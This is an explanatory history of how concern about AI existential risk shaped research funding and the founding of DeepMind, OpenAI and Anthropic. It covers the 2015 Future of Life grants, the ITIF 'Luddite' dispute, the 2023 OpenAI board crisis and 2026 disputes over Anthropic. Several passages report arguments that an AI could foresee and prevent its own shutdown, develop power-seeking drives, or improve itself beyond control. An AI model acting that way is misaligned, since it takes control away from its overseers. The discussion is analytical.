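Nearly 300 teams applied for grants. The institute chose 37 and planned to pay them about $7 million over up to three years. According to GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant*, the institute planned to spend $6 million of Musk's gift in this round. It kept the remaining $4 million for later, and Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 to the round.

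Some of the money went to people whose main concern was existential risk. Bostrom received $1.5 million, about a fifth of the total, for a joint Oxford-Cambridge research centre on AI policy. Benja Fallenstein of MIRI had a grant to study how to keep superintelligent systems aligned with human values. Anna Salamon, whose talk at Rutgers had provoked Goertzel, received $111,757 to teach rationality skills to AI researchers. Seth Baum, co-author of the survey at AGI-09, was to model how people might build superintelligence. Grace (2015) reported in *New funding for AI Impacts* that the survey group AI Impacts got $49,310.

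Other recipients were leading figures in ordinary AI research. Thomas Dietterich, who has drawn attention to where such institutes get their money, was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main American society. He received a grant to build systems that notice when they face situations their designers never imagined. Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon University, a past AAAI president, received one to make AI systems explain their decisions. Other teams studied legal liability, the economy and human control of weapons. Computer science departments might have wanted to do much of this work anyway, and the grants gave mainstream researchers a financial interest in the new subject.

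### The panel in Washington

On 30 June 2015, in the week of the grant announcement, ITIF held a five-person panel on whether superintelligent computers were really a threat to humanity. The speakers were Atkinson, Veloso, Stuart Russell, MIRI's executive director Nate Soares, and the roboticist Ronald Arkin of Georgia Tech. *ITIF panel on superintelligence with Russell and Soares* (Krakovna, 2015) lists Russell and Veloso as recipients of the institute's grants.

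Soares told the audience that "the call to action is not, 'Stop doing AI,'" according to FedScoop's *Is artificial intelligence a threat?*. He objected that the world spent thousands of person-years and billions of dollars a year on making machines more capable, and very little on making them conform to people's goals. The new grants support his claim about the size of the gap. Spread over three years, $7 million is a little over $2 million a year, or roughly a thousandth of $2 billion.

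Russell compared AI researchers to a driver who heads for a cliff and hopes to run out of petrol first. Medill's *Super intelligent computers* (2015) reported that he still wanted the government to keep funding AI research, because people needed to see where it was leading and change course if they did not like it. Arkin also defended public funding for basic research and thought it was too early to worry about superintelligence. But he called AI researchers "an arrogant crew" who needed outside help, and he told FedScoop that applicants for National Science Foundation grants should describe the social implications of their work. He insisted that this should not limit anyone's research.

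Veloso was the least worried about the danger. She expected that a robot able to play excellent football in 2050 would still not be able to scramble eggs, and she pointed out that texting and hair dryers are dangerous too. But she wanted more research on building protections into AI. A researcher can consistently hold a safety grant and doubt that superintelligence is coming, because a robot that explains itself is useful whether or not it arrives.

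Atkinson wanted the country to double or triple its AI research because he expected it to relieve poverty and cure diseases. He accused some of the other speakers of Luddism and, InsideSources reported, criticised them for suggesting to policymakers and the media "that we could all die". Soares answered that even a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity would matter enormously. This was a more modest argument than the near-certainty Goertzel said he had heard from Soares's predecessors. Soares also admitted that much of the press coverage was sensational and complained that he could hardly appear in an article without two pictures of the Terminator.

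None of the panellists opposed AI research. According to his own think tank's account of the event, ITIF's *Will Super Intelligent Computers Become an Existential Threat to Humanity?*, Atkinson agreed that work on precautions should already be happening. He objected to "doomsday scenarios" because he thought they might reduce research funding or cause a backlash that halted progress. The speakers therefore disagreed mainly about what scientists should say in public, and less about what should be funded.

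Atkinson and Russell had one technical disagreement that mattered. Atkinson expected very intelligent machines, but thought they would have no intentions of their own for a very long time. Russell argued that a system that plans further ahead than people do, and whose goals differ slightly from theirs, could foresee an attempt to switch it off and prevent it, even without becoming conscious. If Russell was right, Atkinson's reassurances did not address this danger.

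### The Luddite Award

ITIF named its award after the English workers who smashed textile machinery in the early nineteenth century. The ten nominees for 2015 included states that restricted automatic licence-plate readers, the paper industry for opposing electronic labels, campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons, and "alarmists" about an AI apocalypse. ITIF counted Musk, Hawking and Bill Gates in the last group.

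ITIF announced in January 2016 that the alarmists had won with 27% of a public vote. That was well above the 10% that each nominee would have received from an even split, but most voters chose another nominee. The voters were only the people who took part in a think tank's online poll, so the result provides very little evidence of what Americans thought of AI.

Atkinson conceded that neither Musk nor Hawking was personally a Luddite. He found it hard to think of anyone who invested as much as Musk in advancing AI, and called this ironic. It also fits poorly with his theory, because the best-known alarmist was putting money into the field. The Kurzweil Library's *AI 'alarmists' nominated for 2015 'Luddite Award'* (2015) noted that ITIF's statement left out OpenAI, which Musk and his associates had launched that month with a promised $1 billion.

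Atkinson also objected to warnings about harms other than existential risk. ITIF's *It's Going to Kill Us and Other Myths* (2016) lists five supposed myths about AI: that it will exterminate humanity, destroy most jobs, make people stupid, end privacy and enable bias. The report compares AI to shovels and tractors and tells policymakers to do everything possible to speed it up. AI ethics researchers who warned of bias would have faced the same accusation as Bostrom.

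### How Atkinson expected fear to reach research budgets

Atkinson's statements from these months add up to a chain of causes:

1. Films, books and famous scientists persuade the public that AI might destroy humanity, and a press in search of clicks amplifies them.
2. Policymakers hear the story so often that they begin to accept it.
3. Legislators become reluctant to support AI, because none of them wants to be known as "the godfather of the technology that destroyed the human race".
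4. Support for research erodes. Money to control AI may survive, but money to enable it dries up, and private investment suffers as well.
5. AI advances more slowly, and so do incomes, health care and protection of the environment.

Michael Shermer's objection to long chains of conditions applies to this scenario too. Atkinson wrote that paranoia about evil machines had been part of popular culture for more than 200 years. Governments funded AI research for several decades of that period, so popular fear cannot be enough to stop them. Atkinson could reply that 2015 was different because the warnings now came from scientists. That part of the argument is plausible, since a senator would find it harder to ignore Stephen Hawking than *The Terminator*.

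The third step is weaker. A legislator who believes that AI could end the human race might cut funding for AI research, but might equally fund research on keeping AI under control. Atkinson acknowledged this, though he considered such funding a poor substitute. The 2015 grants suggest that the two kinds of research overlap considerably, since a system that recognises unfamiliar situations is both safer and better. A laboratory that lost a grant for "enabling" AI could do much the same work with a grant for "controlling" it.

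Private money needs a separate explanation, because investors do not stand for election. ITIF's award announcement simply added private investment to the things that panic might discourage, and gave no example of an investor or legislator who had pulled back. Atkinson himself said cautiously that the campaign "could potentially" dry up funding. This was a forecast, and he saw no shortage of funding when he made it.

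There is better evidence that public ridicule can harm research. ACM Ubiquity's *Spike those "Luddite" Awards* compared ITIF's prize with the Golden Fleece Awards, which Senator William Proxmire gave out monthly from 1975 to 1988 for wasteful public spending, often to government-funded science. Ed Catmull, co-founder of Pixar, has argued that those awards made researchers afraid of public failure and less willing to take risks. If he is right, politics can discourage research without a formal ban. But Proxmire mocked projects for being useless, and nobody made that charge against superintelligence. The precedent makes Atkinson's claim that warnings would reduce AI funding a little more plausible, but it also makes it rather odd that he responded with a mocking award.

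The same article claimed, without giving figures, that a handful of technology companies supplied most of ITIF's funding, and it suggested that the award might have been meant to please them. Critics direct a similar suspicion at the non-profits. Both suspicions have the same weakness, because a donor's interest in a conclusion does not make it false.

### Russell and Tegmark's reply

Three days after the nominations, Russell and Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who led the Future of Life Institute, replied in *Think-tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites* (2015). They denied that they wanted to slow AI research and said they wanted to ensure that it could continue, by keeping AI beneficial. They wrote that Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener had also thought that machines cleverer than people could cause trouble, and that "luddite" had lost its meaning if it covered Turing, Wiener, Gates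 and Musk.

They then used Atkinson's concern for funding against him, arguing that without answers to the safety questions, an accident might reduce public confidence and slow research. Their example was the "Flash Crash", a sudden collapse of share prices in which automated trading played a part. On this view, a real failure is the most likely thing to frighten legislators, so warnings that help prevent one protect research funding. The argument is attractive, but it too was a forecast, and they reported no cuts to AI research as a result of the Flash Crash.

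Their most direct reply was that the money had not dried up. AI had received more investment than ever during the two years in which the debate grew heated, and OpenAI's billion was arguably the largest AI funding initiative in history. Gizmodo made the same point, citing the billions that companies were spending on AI around the world. This is good evidence that warnings had not caused a collapse, but investment might have risen even faster without them. A total that includes corporate spending also does not show what was happening to public grants, which were the part Atkinson's legislators controlled. AI funding kept growing after 2015, but the same difficulty applies to the later figures.

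Russell and Tegmark were less fair when they wrote that Atkinson seemed to want researchers to hide risks from the public to protect their funding. Atkinson had supported safety research in front of Russell and had complained about people who harped on the threat "too much". But he never said how much would be acceptable. If any public mention of extinction counted as a doomsday scenario, a researcher who thought extinction possible would have had to keep quiet about it.

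### What the sceptical researchers objected to

Several prominent AI researchers also disliked the warnings, but their best-known objections were that the danger was remote or imaginary, not that discussing it would reduce funding.

Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, compared fear of killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. He thought the future was too uncertain for anyone to do useful work on such a distant problem, and that clearer, more immediate problems should come first. According to a reply quoted in the longer survey by Yampolskiy and a co-author, nobody was trying to move billions of people to Mars, while companies and governments were already devoting huge resources to more capable AI, so a better comparison would be a plan to move the human race there without considering what people would breathe. Ng had a reasonable point about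 how hard it is to prepare for an unknown technology. But the reply is a strong answer to his view that more immediate problems should come first, since preparing for the technology might take longer than developing it.

Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, complained about the news coverage of long-term risk and blamed Bostrom's book for it. He had surveyed AI researchers and believed that their answers refuted Bostrom's surveys about when human-level AI would arrive. MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* replied that the book was influential because it explained the problem, and that Etzioni had not addressed that explanation. Better surveys might change how urgent the problem looks, but they would not show whether a superintelligence would be controllable. Etzioni was already familiar with the subject,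 and Yampolskiy calls him an early leader in AI safety.

Yann LeCun, head of AI research at Facebook, argued that evolution gave people the desire to control resources and influence others, and that engineers have no reason to build such drives into a machine. He said a robot would destroy everything in its path while fetching coffee only if its makers were brilliant enough to build it but too stupid to add any obvious safeguards. Yampolskiy answers that research shows such drives emerging for economic and game-theoretic reasons, which is close to Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis. LeCun's argument relies on engineers finding safeguards that work. The 2015 grants paid people to study that problem, so his argument gives little reason to withhold the money.

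Opinion within the profession was also shifting. In 2009 an AAAI panel on the long-term future of AI was sceptical of an intelligence explosion and suggested telling people outside the field how unlikely the radical outcomes were. In 2015 AAAI's president signed the open letter and accepted a safety grant.

### The advice to keep quiet

Yampolskiy's catalogue of about 35 objections to AI risk, sorted into six groups, has a separate entry for the worry about funding. Under the heading "Keep it Quiet", he records the view that researchers should avoid discussing the risks in public because raising concerns may endanger research money, invite government regulation and perhaps bring on another AI winter. He files this among the biased objections, next to the complaint that safety work slows research down. He does not name anyone who gave this advice, and he does not rebut it in the entry.

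The fear of another AI winter is different from Atkinson's fear. Atkinson thought legislators would abandon AI because they believed it might succeed too well. Past winters came largely from disappointment, so a researcher who fears another one should also want AI's boosters to keep quiet.

The advice not to mention AI risk has no bearing on whether the risk is real, whatever its effect on budgets. Russell lists it among the ways of deflecting the problem, in which people accept that a risk exists but argue against mentioning it. The advice also undermines the sceptics, because if researchers have a financial reason to sound reassuring, outsiders cannot easily tell which of them believe what they say. Had the open letter's signatories stayed silent in January 2015, Musk would not have had the reason he gave for his $10 million.

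Yampolskiy uses Baum's 2018 distinction between intellectual scepticism, which aims to understand a question better, and politicised scepticism, which serves some other purpose. The familiar examples of politicised scepticism come from industries that cast doubt on a danger to protect their profits. Protecting a field's grants and reputation is a less obvious form, and it fits the advice to keep quiet well. It fits ITIF only partly, because Atkinson openly wanted to change policy but also seems to have believed what he said about the distant future.

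Baum's test also applies to the people giving the warnings. An open letter that asks for research money has a political purpose, and Baum held one of the grants that followed. Neither fact is evidence about whether superintelligence is dangerous. Baum's first recommendation was that people who discuss superintelligence should learn to recognise politicised scepticism. Honest sceptics have reason to follow it, because even if LeCun doubted the danger on purely scientific grounds, a lobbyist could still quote him against a safety rule.

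## How concern about risk helped to found and fund AGI companies

People who feared AGI had already put money into DeepMind when Atkinson warned in 2015 that fear would dry up AI funding. Two of them, Elon Musk and the investor Peter Thiel, were about to pledge more to OpenAI. Shane Legg had suggested in 2009 that the Singularity Institute do this kind of investing itself.

### Legg's plan for an AGI venture fund

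Legg knew both sides, having worked for Goertzel at an earlier AI company and received a $10,000 prize from the institute's Canadian arm for his doctoral work on machine superintelligence. In a 2009 blog post, he wrote that the institute seemed to think AGI so dangerous that only one centrally coordinated project, leading to a provably correct design, could be safe. He compared this to betting on a single horse, "and a highly constrained horse at that", and thought the approach would almost certainly fail.

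He wanted the institute to become "a kind of AGI VC company" instead. It would back several promising teams, drop those that made no progress and take on others with new ideas. In the background it would develop general ideas about safety. Once a team began to make serious progress, everyone would concentrate on making that team's design as safe as possible.

The plan would appeal to anyone who doubts that outsiders can influence a developer, because the institute would control the team's funding. But a team that starts to succeed can find other investors, so the institute would probably lose its influence just when it needed it. The plan also leaves much of the safety work until late, which is reasonable if progress is gradual, as Goertzel expected, but very risky if Yudkowsky was right about a hard takeoff.

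Legg took the danger seriously when he proposed it. On 31 October 2009 he gave a talk in London that ended with a slide called "the Halloween Scenario", a vision of the early 2020s. David Wood (2009), in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020’s*, thought the slide deserved more attention than the 42 before it. Two years later Legg told LessWrong that AI was his number one risk for the century, with an engineered pathogen a close second.

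The institute continued to back a single project. In a conversation that GiveWell (2011) recorded, its representatives said they were still laying the groundwork for a project to build Friendly AI, which might later cost several million dollars. They had no immediate plans for more funding. An organisation of that size could hardly have financed several AGI teams, but some of its donors could have.

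### DeepMind and Vicarious find investors

Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, was one of the institute's largest donors and had started the Singularity Summit with Yudkowsky and the inventor Ray Kurzweil in 2006. Legg and Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist and former chess prodigy, spoke at the 2010 summit in San Francisco while they were setting up DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman. According to Cade Metz's history *Genius Makers*, they had come partly to meet Thiel, and Yudkowsky introduced them to him at a party at Thiel's house. Hassabis talked to him about chess, and Thiel's firm later invested about £1.4 million.

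Jaan Tallinn, who had told Karnofsky how much he valued the institute's warnings, also invested in DeepMind, as did Musk. In 2014 Musk told CNBC that he had put money into AI companies to keep an eye on a potentially dangerous technology, not to make a profit. An investor might give that reason for any stake, but it is consistent with the warnings Musk gave later that year.

Vicarious, a Californian company trying to reach AGI through computer vision, raised $15 million in 2012 from Thiel's Founders Fund and Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna. Moskovitz later became the main patron of AI safety work, but Good Ventures had not yet made AI risk one of its causes. His investment therefore shows that AGI companies and safety work shared a funder, but it is weaker evidence that concern about risk motivated him to invest.

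The Vicarious round alarmed some of the institute's followers. One imagined that it would prompt $450 million of similar investment over ten years, with a third going to basic AGI research, enough to pay for about 1,500 person-years. Another replied that researchers in AI-related fields probably already put in 10,000 person-years every year. On those figures, the investment would add 1.5% to each year's total, though work aimed directly at AGI might have a disproportionate effect.

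A third follower proposed an investment fund in *Create a Direct Friendly AGI Investment Vehicle*, a comment on LessWrong. The fund would spread savers' money over relatively safe AGI designs, with the institute acting as a safety rating agency. The comment noted that Thiel's group had backed both DeepMind and Vicarious and that leading figures from both companies had spoken at the summit. But it assumed that the founders had needed a better pitch than a promise of friendliness. DeepMind was starting with games and Vicarious with vision, and both hoped to sell something along the way.

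Google bought DeepMind in 2014 for a reported £400 million and agreed to set up an ethics board, as the founders had demanded. The sale ended whatever influence Thiel, Tallinn and Musk had as shareholders. Vicarious was much less successful, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, bought it in 2022 for a reported $100 million. An investor worried about risk could therefore speed up AGI a great deal or hardly at all, or do so mainly for the benefit of a larger company.

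### OpenAI starts as an answer to Google

After the sale, Musk and Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up incubator Y Combinator, worried about Google's lead. In an essay in early 2015, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" (quoted in Sowetan's *Tech leaders and governments split over ‘AI doom’ fears*, 2026). In emails that year, which became public through Musk's later lawsuit, the two men moved from that fear to a plan for a company.

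On 25 May 2015 Altman told Musk that he thought it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought someone other than Google should do it first. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" in which a non-profit would hold the technology for the world while its researchers earned start-up pay. A month later he proposed five people to govern it: Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, Moskovitz and himself. He wrote that safety should be "a first-class requirement". Musk agreed to all of these proposals.

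In November, shortly before the launch, Musk objected that $100 million would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending. He told Altman to announce $1 billion and promised to cover whatever others didn't give. He donated about $38 million. OpenAI has said that its other donors gave more than $90 million, so the non-profit received well under a fifth of the $1 billion that Russell and Tegmark had cited against Atkinson.

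Arguments about existential risk also shaped what OpenAI was willing to share. In January 2016 one of its founders circulated an essay arguing that if a hard takeoff is possible, and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything helps the least scrupulous builder. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He wrote that the "open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI, and that it was fine not to share the science. Musk wrote back that he agreed.

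The founders then began to fear each other. In September 2017, during talks about turning OpenAI into a for-profit company, Sutskever and Greg Brockman wrote to Musk about his worry that Hassabis would create an "AGI dictatorship". They shared this worry, so they refused to create a structure in which Musk could become a dictator. Musk replied that he would stop funding OpenAI unless they committed to keeping it a non-profit. He left the board in February 2018. OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019, and Microsoft invested $1 billion in it that summer.

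Musk sued in 2024, claiming that Altman and Brockman had betrayed the purpose of his gift, and the case went to trial in Oakland on 28 April 2026. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #73* describes evidence that embarrassed both sides. Altman said that Musk had wanted "total control" of any for-profit and had speculated about leaving it to his children. Musk's lawyers produced Brockman's private journal, in which he asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" a few weeks after telling his co-founders in January 2018 that their fiduciary duty should be to humanity. When Musk told the jury that AI could kill everyone, the judge sent the jurors out and forbade him to mention extinction again.

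On 18 May, the jury decided in less than two hours that Musk had sued too late. It did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission, and Musk has said he will appeal. The emails and the diary are still the best evidence of the founders' motives. They suggest that fear of AGI, fear of rivals and the wish to be rich all motivated the founders early on, and often motivated the same people.

### Open Philanthropy's grant and board seat

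In March 2017 Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million over three years, nearly as much as Musk gave in total. The foundation said it expected most of the benefit to come from its partnership with OpenAI, particularly the chance to influence how the company dealt with safety and governance. Holden Karnofsky, who ran the foundation, joined OpenAI's board as part of the arrangement.

The foundation also disclosed that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both then OpenAI researchers, were its technical advisers and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Daniela Amodei. These ties probably gave the foundation a better understanding of OpenAI than most donors could get, but they also made it harder for anyone to assess the grant independently.

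The seat's effect is hard to judge. Karnofsky was on the board when OpenAI created its for-profit subsidiary, and a single director could not have prevented that. He might have improved its safeguards in ways that outsiders never saw. He left in 2021, when his wife and brother-in-law were starting a competitor. Helen Toner, a Georgetown University researcher who had once worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board that year.

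### A group leaves to found Anthropic

Dario Amodei led much of the research behind GPT-3, the 2020 model that showed how much a language model could improve by being made larger. He and several colleagues left OpenAI around the end of that year and founded Anthropic in 2021. They disagreed with Altman's direction for the company, including how it released and sold its models, according to Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026). Amodei has since said that it is unproductive to argue with someone else's vision and better to leave with people you trust and carry out your own.

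Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round, of $124 million, and Moskovitz took part. In 2022 the company raised another $580 million, about $500 million of it from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, then one of effective altruism's biggest donors. Most of Anthropic's first $700 million therefore came from people who said they were worried about AI or who gave to groups that were. FTX collapsed that November, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. The bankruptcy estate sold FTX's Anthropic shares in 2024 for more than $1.3 billion.

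Google and Amazon soon invested much larger sums. When Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, it raised over $81 billion, more than a hundred times what it had raised in its first two rounds. Donors who feared AGI mattered most at the beginning, when few ordinary investors would have backed a new laboratory whose founders talked about catastrophe.

### The argument for building in order to be safe

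Altman's email of May 2015 already contained most of the case that OpenAI and then Anthropic made for their existence. It has three premises:

1. Somebody will build AGI whether or not careful people take part.
2. The result depends on who builds it, so careful builders should be in the lead.
3. A leading company can influence its competitors, governments and safety research in ways that an outsider cannot.

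If all three hold, someone who thinks AGI might kill everyone can still have good reason to build it. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models calls this a calculated bet.

The claim that AGI is coming anyway looks strong to a company considering stopping alone, because its rivals would carry on. It is weaker when all the leading companies make it, since each is then treating the others' decisions as if they could not change. Amodei himself called for a coordinated slowdown in September 2026, which would make no sense if nobody could affect the pace. The claim amounts to a forecast that coordination will fail, and companies that act on it make that failure more likely.

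A pause that only some companies obey could also backfire. In *Pause For Thought*, an account of a 2023 debate among people who all considered AI dangerous, the blogger Scott Alexander described the worry that the companies most likely to obey a pause are those that care most about safety. This is a good argument against a badly enforced pause, but it gives less support to founding another company, because that adds one more competitor that any agreement has to include.

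The second premise requires careful builders to be safer in practice, and to stay that way. Anthropic's early behaviour is the best evidence for this premise. By its own account, it had a capable model in the spring of 2022 and chose not to release it, partly to avoid speeding up the competition. OpenAI sped up the competition anyway by releasing ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic released Claude the following March. Within weeks, TechCrunch reported that Anthropic had told investors in a fundraising document that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 might be too far ahead for anyone to catch.

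After the White House accord of September 2026, Anthropic put it more bluntly, commenting that "you can't do safety from second place". The policy advocate Nathan Calvin included the remark in a list of complaints. Amodei replied with a list of sacrifices the company had made, including a delayed model release, strict filtering of biological information, a refusal to sell to companies based in China and a clash with the Pentagon. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, discusses both lists. The sacrifices are real, and a company that cared only about growth would have avoided some of them. But they don't show that safety work requires being in first place, and Anthropic was far from first when it made its most cautious decision, in 2022.

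The evidence of Anthropic's influence on other developers is mixed. In 2023 it published a Responsible Scaling Policy, in which it promised not to train or release models above certain levels of danger without matching safeguards. OpenAI published a comparable framework that December and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024, apparently following Anthropic's example. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally if the safeguards were missing, and competitors could copy that too.

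Shaya Zarkesh, a former Anthropic researcher, argued in a letter to his old colleagues that high standards at one company do little to influence others without trust and communication between them, according to EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs* (2026). Anthropic has also used a more direct route to influence, spending money on elections. It helped to fund the pro-regulation group described in NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

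The three premises leave out a cost, because a new company may also make the race faster. A rough way to weigh this is to ask whether

chance that the newcomer leads × reduction in risk if it does > extra risk from a faster race

Suppose, for illustration, that a careful leader would lower the chance of catastrophe by 10 percentage points and that the newcomer has a 30% chance of leading. Entering the race then lowers the risk by 3 points on average, which is worthwhile if speeding up development adds less risk than that. If competition makes the newcomer less careful, so that it would lower the risk by only 2 points if it led, the benefit falls to 0.6 points. Good influence on competitors would add to the benefit. Nobody can measure any of these quantities, and the founders who estimate them have a large financial stake in the answer.

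### Whether each new company speeds up the race

In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He said that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, had helped DeepMind to raise money when hardly anyone would fund AGI research, and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. He added that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for this. Altman was teasing a critic, and his overall claim is hard to believe because Yudkowsky trained no models and financed no laboratories. But the details are sound, since the Singularity Summit brought Legg and Hassabis together with Thiel, and Altman founded OpenAI out of a fear that Yudkowsky had helped to spread.

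Yudkowsky has complained that OpenAI's launch destroyed an emerging spirit of cooperation among AI developers by shifting attention to who would control AGI. The wide support for the open letter of January 2015 suggests that some of this spirit did exist. It might not have lasted long even without OpenAI, since Musk and Altman were already worried about Google.

Distrust of Google led to the founding of OpenAI, and distrust of OpenAI led to the founding of Anthropic. Musk started xAI in 2023 and said he wanted a safer alternative to existing companies. Each founder could reasonably think that another careful company would help, but together they created more competition than any of them said they wanted.

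The effect on speed is clearest with ChatGPT. Google had a conversational model in 2021 but held it back. After ChatGPT's success, Google's managers declared a "code red" and hurried out a rival product. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said he wanted people to know that his company had made Google "dance". But Google researchers had invented the transformer, the design behind all these models, in 2017, and any rich company could have discovered that larger models work better. Without OpenAI, similar systems would probably have appeared later, but perhaps only by a year or two.

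The YouTube commentator Liron Shapira raises a different objection. In a debate described in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025), he accepted that Anthropic's employees are sincerely worried, but called the company the worst offender because if the worried people are building AI, "that makes it okay for anybody to build AI". His opponent, Rob Miles, thought Anthropic was well placed to work on safety but agreed that it would be better if nobody were moving towards superintelligence. They disagreed mainly about what a worried person should do while others continue to pursue it.

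### The OpenAI board crisis of November 2023

The case for letting careful companies build AGI depends on someone being able to stop a company that becomes careless. OpenAI had given that job to the board of its non-profit, which controlled the profit-making subsidiary. The directors had to put the mission of making AGI benefit humanity ahead of investors' interests. The company capped its first investors' profits at 100 times their stake and warned them to view the investment "in the spirit of a donation". A majority of directors had to be independent and hold no shares. The board could dismiss the chief executive and would decide when OpenAI had reached AGI, at which point Microsoft's rights to the company's technology would end.

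In the autumn of 2023 the board had six members. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever worked for the company. The other three were Toner, technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora. Toner and McCauley had links with effective altruism.

In October Toner and two co-authors published *Decoding Intentions*, a paper on how governments and companies can make their promises believable. It recommended costly signals, meaning actions whose drawbacks would deter an insincere party. As an example, it praised Anthropic for holding Claude back, and contrasted this with the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT's release appeared to have spurred. Toner was a director of OpenAI, and the paper compared the company unfavourably with its closest competitor on the issue over which the two had split. Altman told colleagues that publishing it while the Federal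 Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI was damaging. According to Toner, he then misled other directors to try to get her removed.

She has also said that the directors were already discussing whether to dismiss Altman. By her account, they had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, and he had given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Sutskever sent the independent directors a 52-page memo in which he accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying. On 17 November, Sutskever, Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid". They explained almost nothing else, so employees and investors had to guess at the reasons.

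OpenAI's employees were about to sell shares to investors at a price that valued the company at $86 billion, and the sale was unlikely to go ahead without Altman. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion and had no vote on the board, but it controlled the computers OpenAI depended on, and within three days it offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave, including Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal. Money does not explain every signature, since many employees admired Altman and nobody had told them what he was supposed to have done.

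Executives warned the directors that the company would collapse. Toner reportedly answered that a collapse could be consistent with the mission. The remark shocked employees, but it follows from the charter, because a non-profit that exists to make AGI safe might achieve more by closing than by continuing. The directors also approached Anthropic about a merger, which Amodei declined.

Messages shown to the jury in Musk's case show some of the bargaining. After speaking to the board, Mira Murati, the interim chief executive, wrote to Altman that things looked "directionally very bad" for him. The Center for AI Safety also describes messages in which Altman, Murati and Nadella discussed who should sit on a new board. Altman returned after five days. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats, and D'Angelo stayed. The board had the legal power to remove a chief executive, but it could not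 keep the company running afterwards without the staff and Microsoft.

A law firm hired to review the dismissal concluded in March 2024 that it resulted from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. OpenAI published only a summary of the review, and the firm reported to the new board. Still, Emmett Shear, who briefly ran the company during the crisis, also said there had been no specific disagreement about safety. The dismissal was therefore not a vote to slow down. People's responses to it show the wider conflict more clearly. The directors saw the company as a means to an end and were willing to sacrifice it, while staff and investors wanted to save it. Toner and McCauley later wrote in *The Economist* that self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit.

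### Safety researchers leave the companies

Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024 with Jan Leike. They had led a team on controlling superintelligence, to which OpenAI had promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by mid-2023. *Fortune* reported that the team never received that share, and Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI dissolved the team. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned a month before they left, told *Fortune* that the number of staff working on AGI safety had fallen from about 30 to 16.

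Many of those who left OpenAI continued to build AI elsewhere. Leike joined Anthropic, as did John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders. Sutskever started a new company, Safe Superintelligence, so the crisis added another safety-focused company to the race.

The departures later spread to other companies. Coxon had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic before he resigned in September 2026. *To slow down or not?*, in The Straits Times, describes his resignation as part of a growing exodus of safety-minded researchers that also includes Josh Engels, who left Google DeepMind that August. Engels fears that companies will let AI systems build their successors before anyone knows how to do so safely. In 2021 an employee who disliked OpenAI's direction could move to a more careful company, but by 2026 some researchers had concluded that no such company was left.

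### The split over Anthropic in November 2026

People who think AI could be catastrophic disagree about strategy. The week after the US midterm elections, the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #85* summarised the disagreement as whether to convince developers to stop advancing capabilities or to make sure that those considered most responsible are in the lead. Eight days later, on the eve of Anthropic's share offering, the Center took a side by publishing the MisAnthropic Statement.

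The statement says that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company" and accuses it of warning about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, while racing to achieve it first. Tegmark, a signatory, said in The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026) that Anthropic's leaders talk of extinction in public and boast to investors in private that self-improvement is their competitive advantage. Some of this was public, since Anthropic's filing for the offering described a "virtuous cycle" in which each Claude helps to build the next, as Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* reported.

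That passage is awkward for the argument that careful builders should lead, because Anthropic describes the same thing to shareholders as an advantage and to the public as something that might escape control. The company could answer that both descriptions are true and that this is why it wants to be in front. But that answer would justify almost any increase in speed, and every competitor that considers itself responsible could give it too.

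Anthropic has a safeguard that resembles OpenAI's old board. Exame notes that an independent body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, can elect a majority of Anthropic's directors even after the share offering. The trustees have never used that power against the wishes of management, staff and investors. OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in 2023, but pressure from staff and investors led to his return as chief executive within five days. Anthropic now has far more shareholders who could oppose a similar move by its trustees.

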